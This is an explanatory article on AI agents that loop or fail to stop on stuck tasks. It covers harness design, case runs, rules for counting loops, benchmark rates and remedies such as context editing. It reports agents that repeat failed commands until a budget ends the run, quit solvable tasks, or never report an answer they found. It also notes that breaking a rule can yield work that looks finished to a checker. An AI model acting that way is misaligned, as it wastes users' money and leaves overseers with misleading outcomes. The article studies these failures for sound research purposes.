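# Looping and failure to stop in long-running AI agents on stuck tasks

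## How an agent run is built and the ways it can end

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. It runs commands, edits files or queries databases, reads each result, and then chooses its next action. An agent may work alone for hundreds of steps, and it can get stuck on a task, meaning that nothing it can do brings the task closer to completion. It should then stop and report the problem, or ask a person. Some agents instead repeat the action that just failed, or try one fruitless variation after another, until a limit on steps, time or money ends the run. Researchers usually call this repetition looping. Agents also make the opposite error of giving up on tasks they could have finished, and most remedies for one error make the other more likely.

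### The agent cycle

A language model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer writes a program around it, the harness (some authors call it a scaffold), which Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, defines as everything between a person and the model's provider that a multi-step agent needs. The harness works in a cycle. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the one inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

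1. The harness assembles the context, which is the text the model will read: general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and the user's request.
2. The model writes a reply. The reply either requests a tool call, such as running a shell command, or is a plain message to the user.
3. If the reply requests a tool call, the harness carries it out, and the environment (a file system, a website, a customer database) returns a result.
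4. The harness appends the request and the result to the context and goes back to step 2.

One pass through this cycle is a turn, or step. Bolin and Joshi use "turn" for the whole stretch between a user's message and the final reply, but single passes are the unit in most research on looping. A run, also called a trajectory or rollout, is one attempt at one task, from the first instruction to the end.

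Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives a small example in its documentation. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a file. In the first turn, the agent runs the tests and gets three failures. In the second, it reads the source file and the test file. In the third, it edits the source and runs the tests again, and they all pass. The fourth reply is a sentence that reports the fix and contains no tool call, so the run ends.

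The context grows with every turn. In Codex, each new context begins with an exact copy of the old one, so a failed command and its error message stay in the text the model reads before each later choice and affect what it does next. A model's context window is the maximum amount of text it can take in at once. When the context approaches that size, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, a step developers call compaction.

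Nothing in the cycle forces it to end. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) gives a minimal version in a few lines of code, built around an infinite loop that exits only when a reply contains no tool call. The code does not test for progress, so a command that fails for the hundredth time continues the loop just as a successful one does. The loop also makes the system useful, since without it the system answers once and stops, as *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) points out.

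### Four endings

Leaving aside crashes and a user who presses a stop button, a run can end in four ways.

- The agent submits. It presents the task as done, in a closing message or through a special completion command.
- The agent declares failure. When it reports truthfully that the task is not done, and why, this is an honest stop.
- The agent asks a person for information, for a decision, or to take the task over. This is escalation. The run may resume once the person has answered.
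- The harness cuts the run off because a budget is spent. A budget is a limit on steps, tool calls, money, time or tokens, the word fragments in which developers measure a model's text.

In a simple harness, the first three endings are the same event. Bolin notes that the final message in Codex often answers the request but may also be a question to the user, and control returns to the user either way. The error labels Anthropic documents for its harness cover runs that reach a turn limit, reach a spending limit, fail too many times to produce a required output format, or hit an error during execution. None of them covers an agent that gives up, so a run that ends with the agent admitting failure would have the same label as a finished task, and someone would have to read the text to tell them apart. Some harnesses have separate tools for different endings, such as Anthropic's tool for asking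 the user a question.

Joshi argues that a harness should record exactly one reason for every ending, because otherwise a run that finished and a run that died look the same. Joshi's catalogue of corner cases includes an error that the harness stores as "completed" and a code path that skips the step counter, so the run never reaches its step limit.

The limits on how long an agent can run vary by harness. *PAST-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for personal agents, lists the limits for several agents. Nanobot stops after 30 iterations or 300 seconds, Hermes after 50 iterations or 300 seconds, and Agent-Zero after 1,200 seconds, with no iteration limit listed. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a default of no limit on turns or spending. Under that default, a run continues until the model writes a reply without a tool call.

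### Four kinds of stuck task

Which of these endings is right depends on what blocks the task.

Some tasks are solvable but beyond the agent's ability. A stronger agent or a human expert would find the solution, but this agent has run out of ideas. It should stop, report that it has not solved the task, and list what it tried so that whoever takes over does not have to repeat that work. Deciding when to stop is hard because the agent cannot easily tell whether its next idea will fail too.

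Other tasks need something from another person, such as a password, a missing file, or a choice between two readings of the instruction. More work will not produce it, so the agent should ask. Joshi separates watched runs, in which a person is there to answer, from unwatched ones. In an unwatched run, the agent can still make an honest stop that names the missing item, so the person can respond when they return.

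A task can also be impossible as specified, because two requirements contradict each other or the thing requested does not exist. The agent should then stop and say which requirement cannot be met. It may propose a substitute, such as a newer version of the program or a looser deadline, but the user has to accept the substitute before the agent delivers it as the result.

The remaining kind is a task that the agent could complete only by breaking a rule. For example, a user might ask for code that passes a set of incorrect tests and forbid changes to the tests. The agent should report the conflict, or ask someone with the authority to lift the rule. Harnesses enforce some rules mechanically. When Anthropic's harness denies a tool call, the model receives a rejection message as the result and, according to Anthropic, typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. Another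 approach is fine as long as it does not produce the forbidden result. This is the one kind of stuck task on which a submission can look flawless, because a checker that inspects only the finished work may not detect that the agent broke a rule.

A cut-off isn't the right ending for any of the four. The user pays for the entire budget and often gets no explanation of what went wrong.

### Two runs that did not stop

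*CLI-Universe* (2026) documents two such runs turn by turn. Its research team built a system that generates practice tasks for agents working in a command-line terminal, then used 6,000 runs by a stronger model on these tasks to train Qwen3-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter model. The trained agent scored 33.4% on Terminal-Bench 2, a collection of hard terminal tasks, while Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in the comparison, scored 57.8%. Both runs below come from this mid-strength agent. The frontier models the team examined repeated themselves less.

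The first task was to download and compile POV-Ray 2.2, an old program for rendering images. The agent fetched a download page with the command `curl`, filtered the text for links, and found none. It then repeated the command, and by about turn 100 it had issued it roughly a hundred times. Near turn 150 the agent wrote that it would switch to archive.org, a public archive of old web pages, but its next command was the same `curl` request. When the run ended after 357 turns, the agent had issued that request 165 times, one search of the file system 151 times, and one text search through a source directory 44 times. That is 360 commands in total, about one per turn.

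POV-Ray 2.2 could still be downloaded. *T1* (2026), a report on training terminal agents by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for success), includes a task of the same name from version 2.1 of the benchmark. The trained agent found that the usual download host no longer served the archive, switched to a working mirror site, and passed all the checks in 65 turns. So the task belongs with those beyond a particular agent's ability, and an honest stop would have been the right ending for the agent in *CLI-Universe* once its few ideas had failed.

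In the second run, the task was to compile CompCert, a compiler for the C language. The environment ended every command after 120 seconds with a timeout error. The agent could request a wait time for each command, and it tried to fix the timeouts by raising that number from 1 second to 300, 1,200, 3,600, 36,000 and finally 72,000 seconds (twenty hours), but the limit stayed at 120 seconds. At turn 12 the agent tried `echo hello`, a command that only prints a word and normally finishes at once, and this also timed out. Since the command didn't involve a compiler, the timeout showed that the fault was in the terminal. The agent continued for another 147 turns, and around turn 80 it blamed the failures on an "extremely slow" environment. None of the run's 163 commands succeeded.

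The CompCert task was impossible in the environment as it stood. It also needed something only other people could provide, since whoever ran the environment could presumably have repaired it. Both descriptions call for nearly the same ending, in which the agent sends a short report soon after turn 12 to someone who can help, saying that even `echo hello` times out.

### Exact loops, varied loops and wandering

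The POV-Ray run is an exact loop. *DeLoop* (2026), a study of how to train agents not to loop, defines a loop as a repeated tool call that returns the same observation. Both conditions are needed, because repeating a command can be ordinary work. Another task in *T1* asked for a single file that works as a program in both Python and C. The agent that solved it had a command repetition rate of 48.7% because it had to run the same two checks after every edit to the file.

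An agent can get stuck in an exact loop even on an easy task. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of customer-service agents, describes a case in which a simulated customer wanted to know the status of one order. Looking it up required no PIN, but the agent, running on Grok 4.6, asked for one anyway, and the simulated customer invented a number. The agent sent that number to the authentication tool 18 times and received the same rejection each time, until a 600-second deadline cut the run off. It had retrieved the order's status during the run but never reported it.

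The CompCert run is a varied loop. Its commands differed, mostly in how long the agent offered to wait, and at one point the agent put the whole job into a single script, but none of the changes addressed the obstacle. A program that compares each command with the previous one would have found few matches. *T1* contains a milder case, in which the model before reinforcement learning attempted the same POV-Ray task. That model worked out that its downloads were error pages and wrote that it should find another source, yet it kept returning to the dead host. Only 6.5% of its commands were repeats, slightly less than the 7.0% in the run that succeeded. The error pages overflowed its context, and half of its 100 turns were taken up by placeholder messages from the harness.

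In wandering, the activity changes from step to step but the task does not advance. One agent in *CLI-Universe* had to write a file of text-replacement rules that generate legal chess moves. It spent all ten turns of its run on small scripts that explored chess notation and never started the file. Another worked for 300 turns on a program that imitates an old type of processor. It looked up the same starting address at least four times, and at turn 145 it diagnosed a missing function that it had already diagnosed and patched at turn 131. Most of these steps would look reasonable on their own, and the lack of progress shows up over a longer stretch. While a run is still going, it is often hard to tell wandering from slow but useful exploration.

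### The premature stop

A premature stop occurs when an agent gives up on a task it could have finished. (*CLI-Universe* uses "premature termination" differently, to mean that the agent declares success without a valid check.) The agent may sincerely believe that it can't finish the task. For example, an agent that found the POV-Ray host dead and sincerely reported the archive as unavailable would have been wrong, because the mirror existed.

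Even an unresponsive terminal can recover. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) describes a run in which the terminal of an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 hung for 82 minutes before recovering. The agent noted several times that the terminal was stuck, at one point calling it "completely unresponsive". For much of that time, the agent's situation resembled the one in the CompCert run, where 159 turns of trying produced nothing.

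## How looping is counted and how common it is

Researchers count loops by using a program or a second language model to apply a rule to the record of a run. The rules differ, so the same run can count as a loop under one rule but not under another.

### Counting rules

In the formulas below, aₜ is the agent's action at step t, meaning the tool it calls together with the arguments it passes.

- Identical calls in a row. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report on tests of agents by AI safety institutes and other public bodies from several countries. They count a run as repetitive if the agent makes the same call with the same arguments in three or more consecutive turns: aₜ = aₜ₋₁ = aₜ₋₂ for some t. One changed character resets the count.
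- Repeated calls within a window. A program turns each action into a short code, or hash, h(aₜ), so that identical actions have identical codes. It keeps the codes of the last W steps and reports a loop when the newest one occurs at least m times among them. This also catches an agent that alternates between two failing commands.
- Repeated blocks. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, built AgentScope, a program that searches the record of a failed run for the step that caused the failure. To find loops, it compares a block of k steps, (nₜ₋ₖ, …, nₜ₋₁), with the k steps that follow, (nₜ, …, nₜ₊ₖ₋₁). The run contains a loop if, for some t, the later block repeats the earlier one in meaning without observable progress. A language model makes that judgement from the purpose, action, reasoning and result of each step, so a reworded command still counts as a repeat.
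- Similar reasoning. Many agents write a short text before each action. If Rₜ is the set of distinct words in the text at step t, the Jaccard similarity of two successive texts is the number of words they share divided by the number of words that occur in either: |Rₜ ∩ Rₜ₋₁| / |Rₜ ∪ Rₜ₋₁|. Seah and colleagues call the reasoning stagnant when this type of measure exceeds 75%.
- Revisited states. Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark*, count a loop whenever the agent returns to a state it has already been in: sₜ = sᵢ for some earlier step i. Their agents move between Wikipedia pages, so the state is the current page. For an agent at a command line, someone would first have to decide which files, processes and settings make up the state.

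Only the block rule takes meaning into account, and it is slow and error-prone. The loop check took about 85 seconds, longer than any other check in AgentScope, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of candidate blocks. In a test set of 303 runs, AgentScope identified the correct failure type out of ten in 42% to 46% of cases. Bi and colleagues had inserted roughly equal numbers of each failure type, so the set doesn't show how often loops occur naturally.

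An invented example shows how much the rules' results can differ. A user asks an agent for the price of a machine part. The supplier shows prices only to logged-in customers, and the agent has no account.

| Step | Action | Resulting page |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the supplier's site for the part | Part page |
| 2 | Click "Show price" | Login page |
| 3 | Go back | Part page |
| 4 | Click "Show price" | Login page |
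| 5 | Go back | Part page |
| 6 | Click "Show price" | Login page |
| 7 | Search the web for "bearing 4410 price" | Search results |
| 8 | Search the web for "bearing 4410 cost" | New search results |
| 9 | Search the web for "bearing 4410 price list" | New search results |
| 10 | Search the web for "cheap bearing 4410" | New search results |

Before step 7 the agent writes, "The supplier hides the price, so I will search the web for it." Before step 8 it writes the same sentence with the word "again" added. The two texts share 11 of 12 distinct words, a similarity of 92%. In the earlier steps the agent's thoughts alternate between clicking and going back, so neighbouring texts share few words.

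| Rule | First report of a loop |
|---|---|
| Same call three turns in a row | Never |
| Same call three times within six steps | Step 6 |
| Two-step block repeats the block before it | Step 5 |
| Reasoning more than 75% similar to the previous step | Step 8 |
| Return to an earlier page | Step 3 |

The revisit rule reports a loop after the agent has pressed the back button once, which is ordinary browsing. The rule for identical calls reports no loop at any point in the run. The window rule reports the loop at step 6, but would report it at step 4 if two repeats within the window were enough. None of the rules detects that the agent learned at step 2 that it needed a login and could have asked for one, which is what matters most to the user.

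### The joint evaluation of January 2026

Early evidence of looping was mostly descriptive. In February 2025, Backlund and Petersson published *Vending-Bench*, in which agents manage a simulated vending-machine business over very long runs. Every model they tested had some runs that went off course, and in some of these the agent fell into what they called "meltdown" loops, from which it rarely recovered. The failures had no clear relation to when the context window filled up. A successor, Vending-Bench 2, ranks models by their bank balance after a simulated year. Later models have earned more, but the balance doesn't measure how often an agent looped.

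Seah and colleagues used explicit rules to count loops. In the cybersecurity part of their exercise, teams from the United Kingdom, the European Union and Australia tested two openly released models, called Model E and Model F in the report. The tasks were 79 "capture the flag" puzzles from Intercode and 40 harder ones from Cybench. In these puzzles, the agent has to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into or decoding something. Each model attempted every task ten times, with command-line and Python tools, a tool for giving up, and a budget of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The loop rates come from these standard runs, before the teams varied the settings.

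| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts with the same call in three or more consecutive turns | 28.9% | 12.4% |
| Attempts with stagnant reasoning | 55.3% | 3.6% |
| Failed attempts in which the agent gave up | Under 10% | About 40% |

Model E looped a little more than twice as often as Model F when measured by actions, and fifteen times as often when measured by reasoning. Part of that gap may come from writing style, since a model that restates its plan before every action will score high on word overlap even when the actions differ. Model F, by contrast, had more repeated actions than repeated thoughts.

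The two models mostly failed in different ways. Model E kept going, and on failed Cybench attempts it usually reached the token limit. Model F often repeated an action for a while and then gave up. Seah and colleagues suspect that the repetition often triggered the decision to give up. In one case, Model F reported that it had submitted the same kind of answer several times and had it rejected each time, and that the challenge was probably too difficult for it.

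Giving up early also lowers a model's measured loop rate, because a short run offers fewer chances to loop. If an agent has a 0.5% chance of starting a loop at any step, its chance of looping at least once in n steps is 1 − 0.995ⁿ, which is 18% for 40 steps and 87% for 400. A model that quits at step 40 would therefore have a much lower measured loop rate than one that continues to step 400, even though both are equally likely to start a loop at any given step. The published percentages are per attempt and are not adjusted for run length.

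Model E looped more than Model F but also succeeded more often. In a comparison of prompts that used slightly different settings, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of Intercode attempts with the standard prompt, and Model F in 56.5%. Model F may have given up too early in some attempts. It solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks in some attempts but not in others, so any time it gave up on one of those tasks, it abandoned a task it could solve. However, the two models differ in more than persistence, and the comparison can't show how many tasks Model F would have solved by continuing.

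Some of the tasks were also broken. A keyword search found signs of a faulty environment, such as timeouts or missing files, in 40% of Model F's failed Intercode attempts and 13% of Model E's. Both models failed one task in all ten attempts. In the example Seah and colleagues show, the agent's machine could not find the web address of a file that opened normally in a browser. In another task, the instructions named a file `encrypt.txt` but the file was actually `encrypt.py`, and this mistake alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. Seah and colleagues think a more capable model could have found a way around such faults. Still, an agent with no other route could reasonably have stopped and reported that the file was unreachable, and a count of surrenders does not distinguish this from quitting a solvable puzzle.

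The rule for stagnant reasoning can classify a run as stagnant when the agent is trying to stop. In one run, the agent wrote at turn 71 that it was giving up because the system no longer responded to its tool calls, and it tried to call the give-up tool. The run continued, and the agent wrote the same text at turn 72. The decision to stop was sensible, but the rule put the run in the stagnant group because the two texts were identical.

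Less repetition does not necessarily mean more progress. The teams also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. When they raised it from 0.55 to 1.15 on Intercode, Model E sent about 142% more distinct tool messages, but its average score fell by about 39%. Much of the added variety was probably wandering, which a rule that looks for repeats would miss. Repetition was still a warning sign in these data, because within a given temperature, attempts with many redundant messages (the total minus the distinct ones) had much lower scores.

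### Loops and recovery in a Wikipedia game

A loop does less harm if the agent gets out of it. Ziomek and colleagues measured whether models do this with a game in which the model starts on one Wikipedia page and has to reach another by following links. The model has 30 steps, and at each one it reads the name of the current page, the target, up to 50 links, and the list of pages it has already visited. A game is easy if the shortest possible route is 3 or 4 links, medium if it is 5 or 6, and hard if it is 7 or 8.

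On easy games, Gemini 3 Pro revisited a page in 13% of cases and still reached the target in 62% of those. On medium games, Kimi K2 and Llama 3.3 70B both looped in 73% of cases, but Kimi K2 recovered in 29% of them and Llama in 17%. Two models with the same loop rate can therefore differ widely in how much the loops cost them. On hard games nearly all models looped more than 80% of the time, and most almost never recovered. The best recovery rates were 12% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 10% for Gemini 3 Pro. (The main text of the paper gives 1% for Opus 4.5 and an appendix gives 12%. Only the higher figure is compatible with the model's overall success rate of 18% on hard games.)

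A single extra visit may be deliberate backtracking, so Ziomek and colleagues also counted visits to a model's most-visited page. On hard games, the average was 7.1 visits for GPT-5 Nano and 6.2 for Kimi K2. With only 30 steps available, these are many more visits than backing out of a dead end would take.

Two games played by Gemini 3 show the difference between a loop that ends and one that doesn't. In the first, the model had to reach the page on the Ionides, a family of art collectors. It went from "Parthenon" to "Athens" at step 9 and made the same choice at step 15, for nearly the same reasons. At step 26, back at "Parthenon", it noted that it had been going in circles around Athens, chose "Ephesus" instead, and won. In the second game, the target was a village in northern India. Apart from a short detour, the model moved back and forth between the pages for two nearby places, Bawal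 and Rewari, from step 8 until the limit. Each page seemed likely to link to the village, but neither did.

Across models, a loop rate one percentage point higher went with a success rate about one point lower. This doesn't establish that looping causes failure, because losing games leave more time for revisits. They always last 30 steps, while a winning game ends as soon as the model reaches the target. Every hard game that Gemini 3 lost contained a revisit, but some of those revisits may have come after the model had already lost its way.

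The game also cannot show whether a model would choose to stop, because the model has to pick a link at every step and cannot give up or ask for help. Every lost game therefore ends in a cut-off. On the hard games, agents that had started to repeat themselves recovered in at most about one case in eight. Little is lost by taking extra steps in a game, so an agent spending a user's money would have more reason to stop.

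### Why HORIZON finds almost no loops

A much larger collection of runs appears to contradict these rates. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) present HORIZON, a set of tests for finding why agents fail as tasks get longer. They gathered 3,132 runs by GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robot arms. Of these, 1,995 failed. A language model sorted the failed runs into seven categories of failure, and its labels agreed well with a human expert's on a sample of 40.

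None of the seven categories covers repetition or failure to end a run. The closest is "history error accumulation", in which an early mistake persists and distorts later steps. One example is an agent that clicks a page element, gets no result, and keeps clicking it. This category accounts for only 0.1% of failures on operating-system tasks, about one run out of 1,282, and none on other tasks. The most common label by far is "planning error", at 64.9% of failures for GPT-5-mini and 46.5% for Claude 4 Sonnet.

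The figure is low because the categories describe causes, while a loop is a pattern in the record that several causes can produce. The same paper's definition of "false assumption", for example, includes infinite repetition. For their short example runs, Wang and colleagues give a labelling procedure that first checks whether an action had no effect. If it had none, the procedure assigns the label "environment" and ends. An agent's forty presses of a button without result could therefore be counted under "environment" and not as a loop.

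In one of the paper's example runs, a web agent had to find the total of a cancelled order. It found the figure, $365.42, and wrote that it would report it after visiting the Video Games section of the shop. It had already left the orders page for that section several times, and it then went there again. The run ended at the 60-step limit without an answer. The paper classifies the run as history error accumulation, but it could also be counted as a loop and, most clearly, as a failure to stop, since the agent had what it needed to finish.

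HORIZON defines the length of a task as the fewest actions a perfect agent would need. This is useful for counting loops because a short task stays short even if an agent fails at it fifty times in a row. In studies that measure difficulty by the number of steps an agent actually took, the longest tasks may include easy ones on which the agent was stuck.

### Missing rates

None of these studies measures how often the strongest models of 2026 loop in ordinary use. The joint evaluation covers two unnamed open models on security puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 are the newest models for which Ziomek and colleagues state loop rates, and both have since had successors. Their test was also a link-clicking game, which has little in common with repairing a program or answering a customer. The POV-Ray and CompCert runs show how extreme a loop can get, but they are single cases.

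Looping rates in practice could be lower or higher. Stronger models solve more tasks and so get stuck less often, and commercial harnesses may interrupt some loops before a user notices them. But users also tend to give stronger models longer and harder work, which adds steps at which a loop can start. On the hardest Wikipedia games, even the best models looped in most cases. Without counts from real runs, we can't tell which effect is larger.

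A useful count would state its rule and thresholds for identifying a loop, and report loops per hundred steps as well as per run, so that a model doesn't score better just by quitting early. It would also separate tasks the agent could have finished from tasks nobody could, because forty failed attempts are a waste of money if the task is impossible but an unfinished search if it isn't. The joint evaluation comes closest because it reports repetition and giving up for the same models, but it doesn't break down either figure by whether the task was solvable.

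## Why agents repeat an action that has just failed

*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) found that small language models became more likely to write a failed call again when the failure was in their context. Most of the increase came from the text of the call itself. A standard harness keeps that text in the context word for word, followed by the error message, which developers expect to steer the model away from the same call.

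### Corrective gain

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. The product of these probabilities along a tool call is the probability that the model writes exactly that call. Gumaan compares this probability before and after a failure. Let C be the context before the attempt, a the call that fails, o_fail the error message, and π(a | C) the probability of writing a after reading C. The corrective gain is

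G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C, a, o_fail)

The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat, and a difference of one nat means a factor of e, about 2.72. The gain is positive when the failure record makes a repeat less likely, as developers intend, and negative when it makes a repeat more likely.

The record adds both the wording of the call and the information that the call failed. To separate their effects, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral reply, o_neutral, which acknowledges the call without revealing whether it worked. The gain then splits into two terms:

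- Copying term = log π(a | C, a, o_neutral) − log π(a | C)
- Meaning term = log π(a | C, a, o_fail) − log π(a | C, a, o_neutral)

The two terms add up to −G. If the model read the error and acted on it, the meaning term would be large and negative.

In an invented example, a model has a 1% chance of writing a certain faulty call. The chance rises to 12% once the call and a neutral reply are in the context, and to 20% if the error message replaces the neutral reply. The copying term is ln(12/1) = 2.48 nats, the meaning term is ln(20/12) = 0.51 nats, and the corrective gain is about −3.00 nats. Copying accounts for 83% of the increase in log probability, the same share that Gumaan measured.

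### What the six models did

Gumaan tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop without a graphics processor. Most measurements come from ToolShed, a simulated office with twelve tools for files, contacts, calendars and messages. Gumaan took correct calls and broke each one in a fixed way. For example, `find_contact(name='Dana Bergmann')` became `find_contact(contact_name='Dana Bergmann')`, which fails because the tool has no argument with that name. Every model faced the same broken calls, because the larger models' own mistakes would have been rarer and harder, making the comparison between sizes unfair.

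Gumaan also tested three of the six models in a second environment, CodeRepair, which used short Python functions with one deliberate bug and real output from the Python interpreter. In both environments, Gumaan fed the models finished text and recorded the probability of each token, so random sampling did not affect the results.

The table shows the ToolShed results. "Repeat probability" is the failed call's share of the total probability of four candidates: the failed call, the correct call and two other wrong calls. "Exact repeats" is the share of cases in which greedy decoding (always picking the most probable next token) would reproduce the failed call token for token. Before the failure, this share was 0% for every model.

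| Model | Gain per token (nats) | Repeat probability before | Repeat probability after | Exact repeats after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −1.21 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | −0.93 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 41% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.71 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.94 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | −1.47 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.92 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0% |
| Average | −1.03 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 19% |

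The gain was negative for all six models and, within each model, on at least 90% of the individual cases, but nearly all of the exact repeats came from the SmolLM2 family. The failed call also became more likely in Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B, but never likely enough for greedy decoding to reproduce it.

A gain of −1.03 nats per token means that the probability of each token in the failed call rose by a factor of about 2.8 on average, since e^1.03 ≈ 2.8. This is a ratio of probabilities, although Gumaan describes it as a factor in the odds. The two are almost the same for unlikely tokens (a rise from 1% to 2.8% multiplies the odds by 2.85), but a rise from 20% to 56% multiplies the odds by about 5. A token that already had a probability above 36% can't rise by the full factor, so the less expected tokens, such as the wrong argument name, must have gained more than the average. The factors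 multiply over a whole call, so a ten-token call becomes about 30,000 times as likely. Such increases are possible only because the models would almost never have written these mistakes unprompted.

Over whole calls in ToolShed, the average gain was −17.4 nats. Copying contributed 14.5 nats of the increase, or 83%, and meaning contributed 2.8. The meaning term was positive, so the content of the error messages also made repeats slightly more likely, perhaps because an explanation of the error mentions the tool and the argument again. In CodeRepair the meaning term was slightly negative, so the content of the interpreter's output made the models less likely to write the same buggy function again, but copying outweighed this effect by a median ratio of about 61 to 1.

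Copying also raises the probability of the correct call, which usually shares most of its tokens with the failed one. In ToolShed, the correct call's log-probability rose by 4.3 nats on average, much less than the failed call's, so overall the record shifted the models towards the failed call.

Gumaan then varied the record for two of the models, SmolLM2-135M and Qwen2.5-0.5B. Neither a one-word error category nor a long message with a hint about the right argument made a measurable difference. When the same call failed a second time, its log-probability rose by a further 3.3 nats. When the record instead contained a different wrong call, the log-probability of the original call was 13.7 nats lower than under the standard record. This rules out the idea that any failure raises the probability of every plausible mistake equally.

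### How a transformer copies

The language models in these studies are transformers, neural networks built around attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Gumaan attributes the copying to induction heads, a kind of attention head that Olsson and colleagues studied in 2022. When the most recent tokens also occurred earlier in the text, an induction head raises the probability of whatever followed them there.

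Suppose the context contains the failed call `find_contact(contact_name='Dana Bergmann')`. When the model starts a new call with `find_contact(`, an induction head finds the same opening in the failed call and makes `contact_name` more likely. If the model writes that token, the match with the old call grows longer, which makes the next token easier to copy. The same mechanism helps with ordinary work, because an agent has to reproduce file names, variable names and formats exactly.

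Repetition also reinforces itself. Gumaan cites a 2022 finding by Xu and colleagues that a language model becomes more likely to generate a sentence the more often it has already appeared in the context. Unlike a model generating open-ended text, an agent gets an error message after each failed attempt, which is a reason not to repeat it, but in Gumaan's measurements a second and a third failure still raised the probability of another repeat.

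Gumaan measured the models' output probabilities but did not look inside the models, so the role of induction heads here is inferred from other research. An explanation based on induction heads would fit the POV-Ray run, in which the agent announced a switch to archive.org and then sent its old `curl` request again, but nobody measured the probabilities in that run.

### Four remedies

If the text of the failed call does most of the damage, changes to that text should work better than changes to the message. Gumaan compared four remedies:

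- An instruction in the prompt not to repeat a call that has already failed.
- Deletion of the failed call and its error, so that the model retries from the earlier context.
- A short description in place of the call, for example a note that attempt 1 at `create_event` failed because an argument was badly formatted. The harness writes it from its own error data without another model call.
- A ban at decoding. The harness blocks the last token of a failed call whenever the model has just written all the tokens before it. Blocking the first token would also rule out a corrected call that begins the same way.

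For this comparison, Qwen2.5-0.5B worked on 24 ToolShed tasks by itself, with greedy decoding and at most six steps per task. A run counted as ending in a loop if it used all six steps and repeated an action.

| Harness | Tasks solved | Failed calls that exactly repeat an earlier failure | Runs that ended in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10 of 24 | 31% | 29% |
| Instruction | 14 of 24 | 24% | 17% |
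| Deletion | 8 of 24 | 80% | 67% |
| Description | 8 of 24 | 16% | 8% |
| Ban | 10 of 24 | 8% | 12% |
| Description and ban | 8 of 24 | 7% | 4% |

The instruction had no clear effect on repetition. The drop from 31% to 24% could easily be due to chance, and in the earlier measurements the instruction barely changed the probability of a repeat. The agent still solved four more tasks with the instruction, and Gumaan has no tested explanation for the difference.

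In the probability measurements, the description removed 76% of the increase that the standard record caused across the six models. On the two models where Gumaan tested it, a bare note that attempt 1 had failed did slightly better than the full description, so the benefit came from leaving out the call's text. When Qwen2.5-0.5B acted freely, the description roughly halved exact repeats, but with only 24 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

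The ban reduced repeats most reliably, though it did not help the agent solve more tasks. In one task, the agent had to convert 88 kilometres to miles and save the result to a file. It wrote `content=str(54.6806)`, which the harness rejected because arguments had to be plain values. Under the standard harness, the agent sent the same call five times. Under the ban, it kept the faulty call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument. None of these altered calls counts as a repeat, so the 8% in the table understates how often the agent was stuck on the same idea.

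A ban can therefore turn an exact loop into a varied one, which would be harder for a loop detector to catch. The ban also gives the agent no reason to stop. Gumaan warns that when actions have lasting effects, an agent that keeps inventing new calls after several failures may do more damage than one that loops. Repetition was also only part of the small model's problem, since 18% of its actions were ordinary prose where the harness expected a tool call.

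Deletion produced by far the most repeats, 80% against 31% under the standard harness, which keeps the failed call in the context. This limits what the negative corrective gain means. The probability measurements used calls that Gumaan constructed and that the models were unlikely to write. In the free runs, the agent made its own mistakes, and under greedy decoding each failed call was already its top choice. Almost any change to the context could therefore make the agent choose a different call, even a change that also encouraged copying. So a record of the failure can be better than no record and still be worse than one that leaves out the wording of the call.

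### When clearing the context helps

The deletion result seems to contradict Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, which recommends clearing the context before every retry. Yang models an attempt as a chain of T tool calls that must all succeed. In a clean context each call fails with probability ε₀. After a failed attempt the context is contaminated, and each call fails with a higher probability ε₁. An attempt succeeds with probability p₀ = (1 − ε₀)^T in a clean context and p₁ = (1 − ε₁)^T in a contaminated one. The chance of at least one success in K attempts is

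- 1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(K−1) if failed attempts stay in the context
- 1 − (1 − p₀)^K if the harness clears the context before each retry

Clearing always does better in this model. This follows from the assumptions that contaminated attempts do worse than clean ones (p₁ < p₀) and that each clean attempt is an independent draw.

Greedy decoding breaks the second assumption. A model that always picks the most probable token will produce the same call when given the same context, and if nothing in the environment has changed, the call will fail again. The chance of success after K clean attempts is then p₀, however large K is. The contaminated formula can't give less than p₀, because each retry at least differs from the last. Greedy decoding also explains the 80% figure in Gumaan's experiment, since four of the five calls are repeats when an agent makes the same failing call five times.

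Most deployed agents choose their tokens with some randomness, so clearing the context can lead to a different attempt. Gumaan limits the warning about deletion to greedy or nearly greedy decoding. Yang also has the agent restart the whole attempt, which gives it more chances to take another route than removing one step does. In the joint evaluation, however, a higher temperature made Model E's actions more varied but lowered its score.

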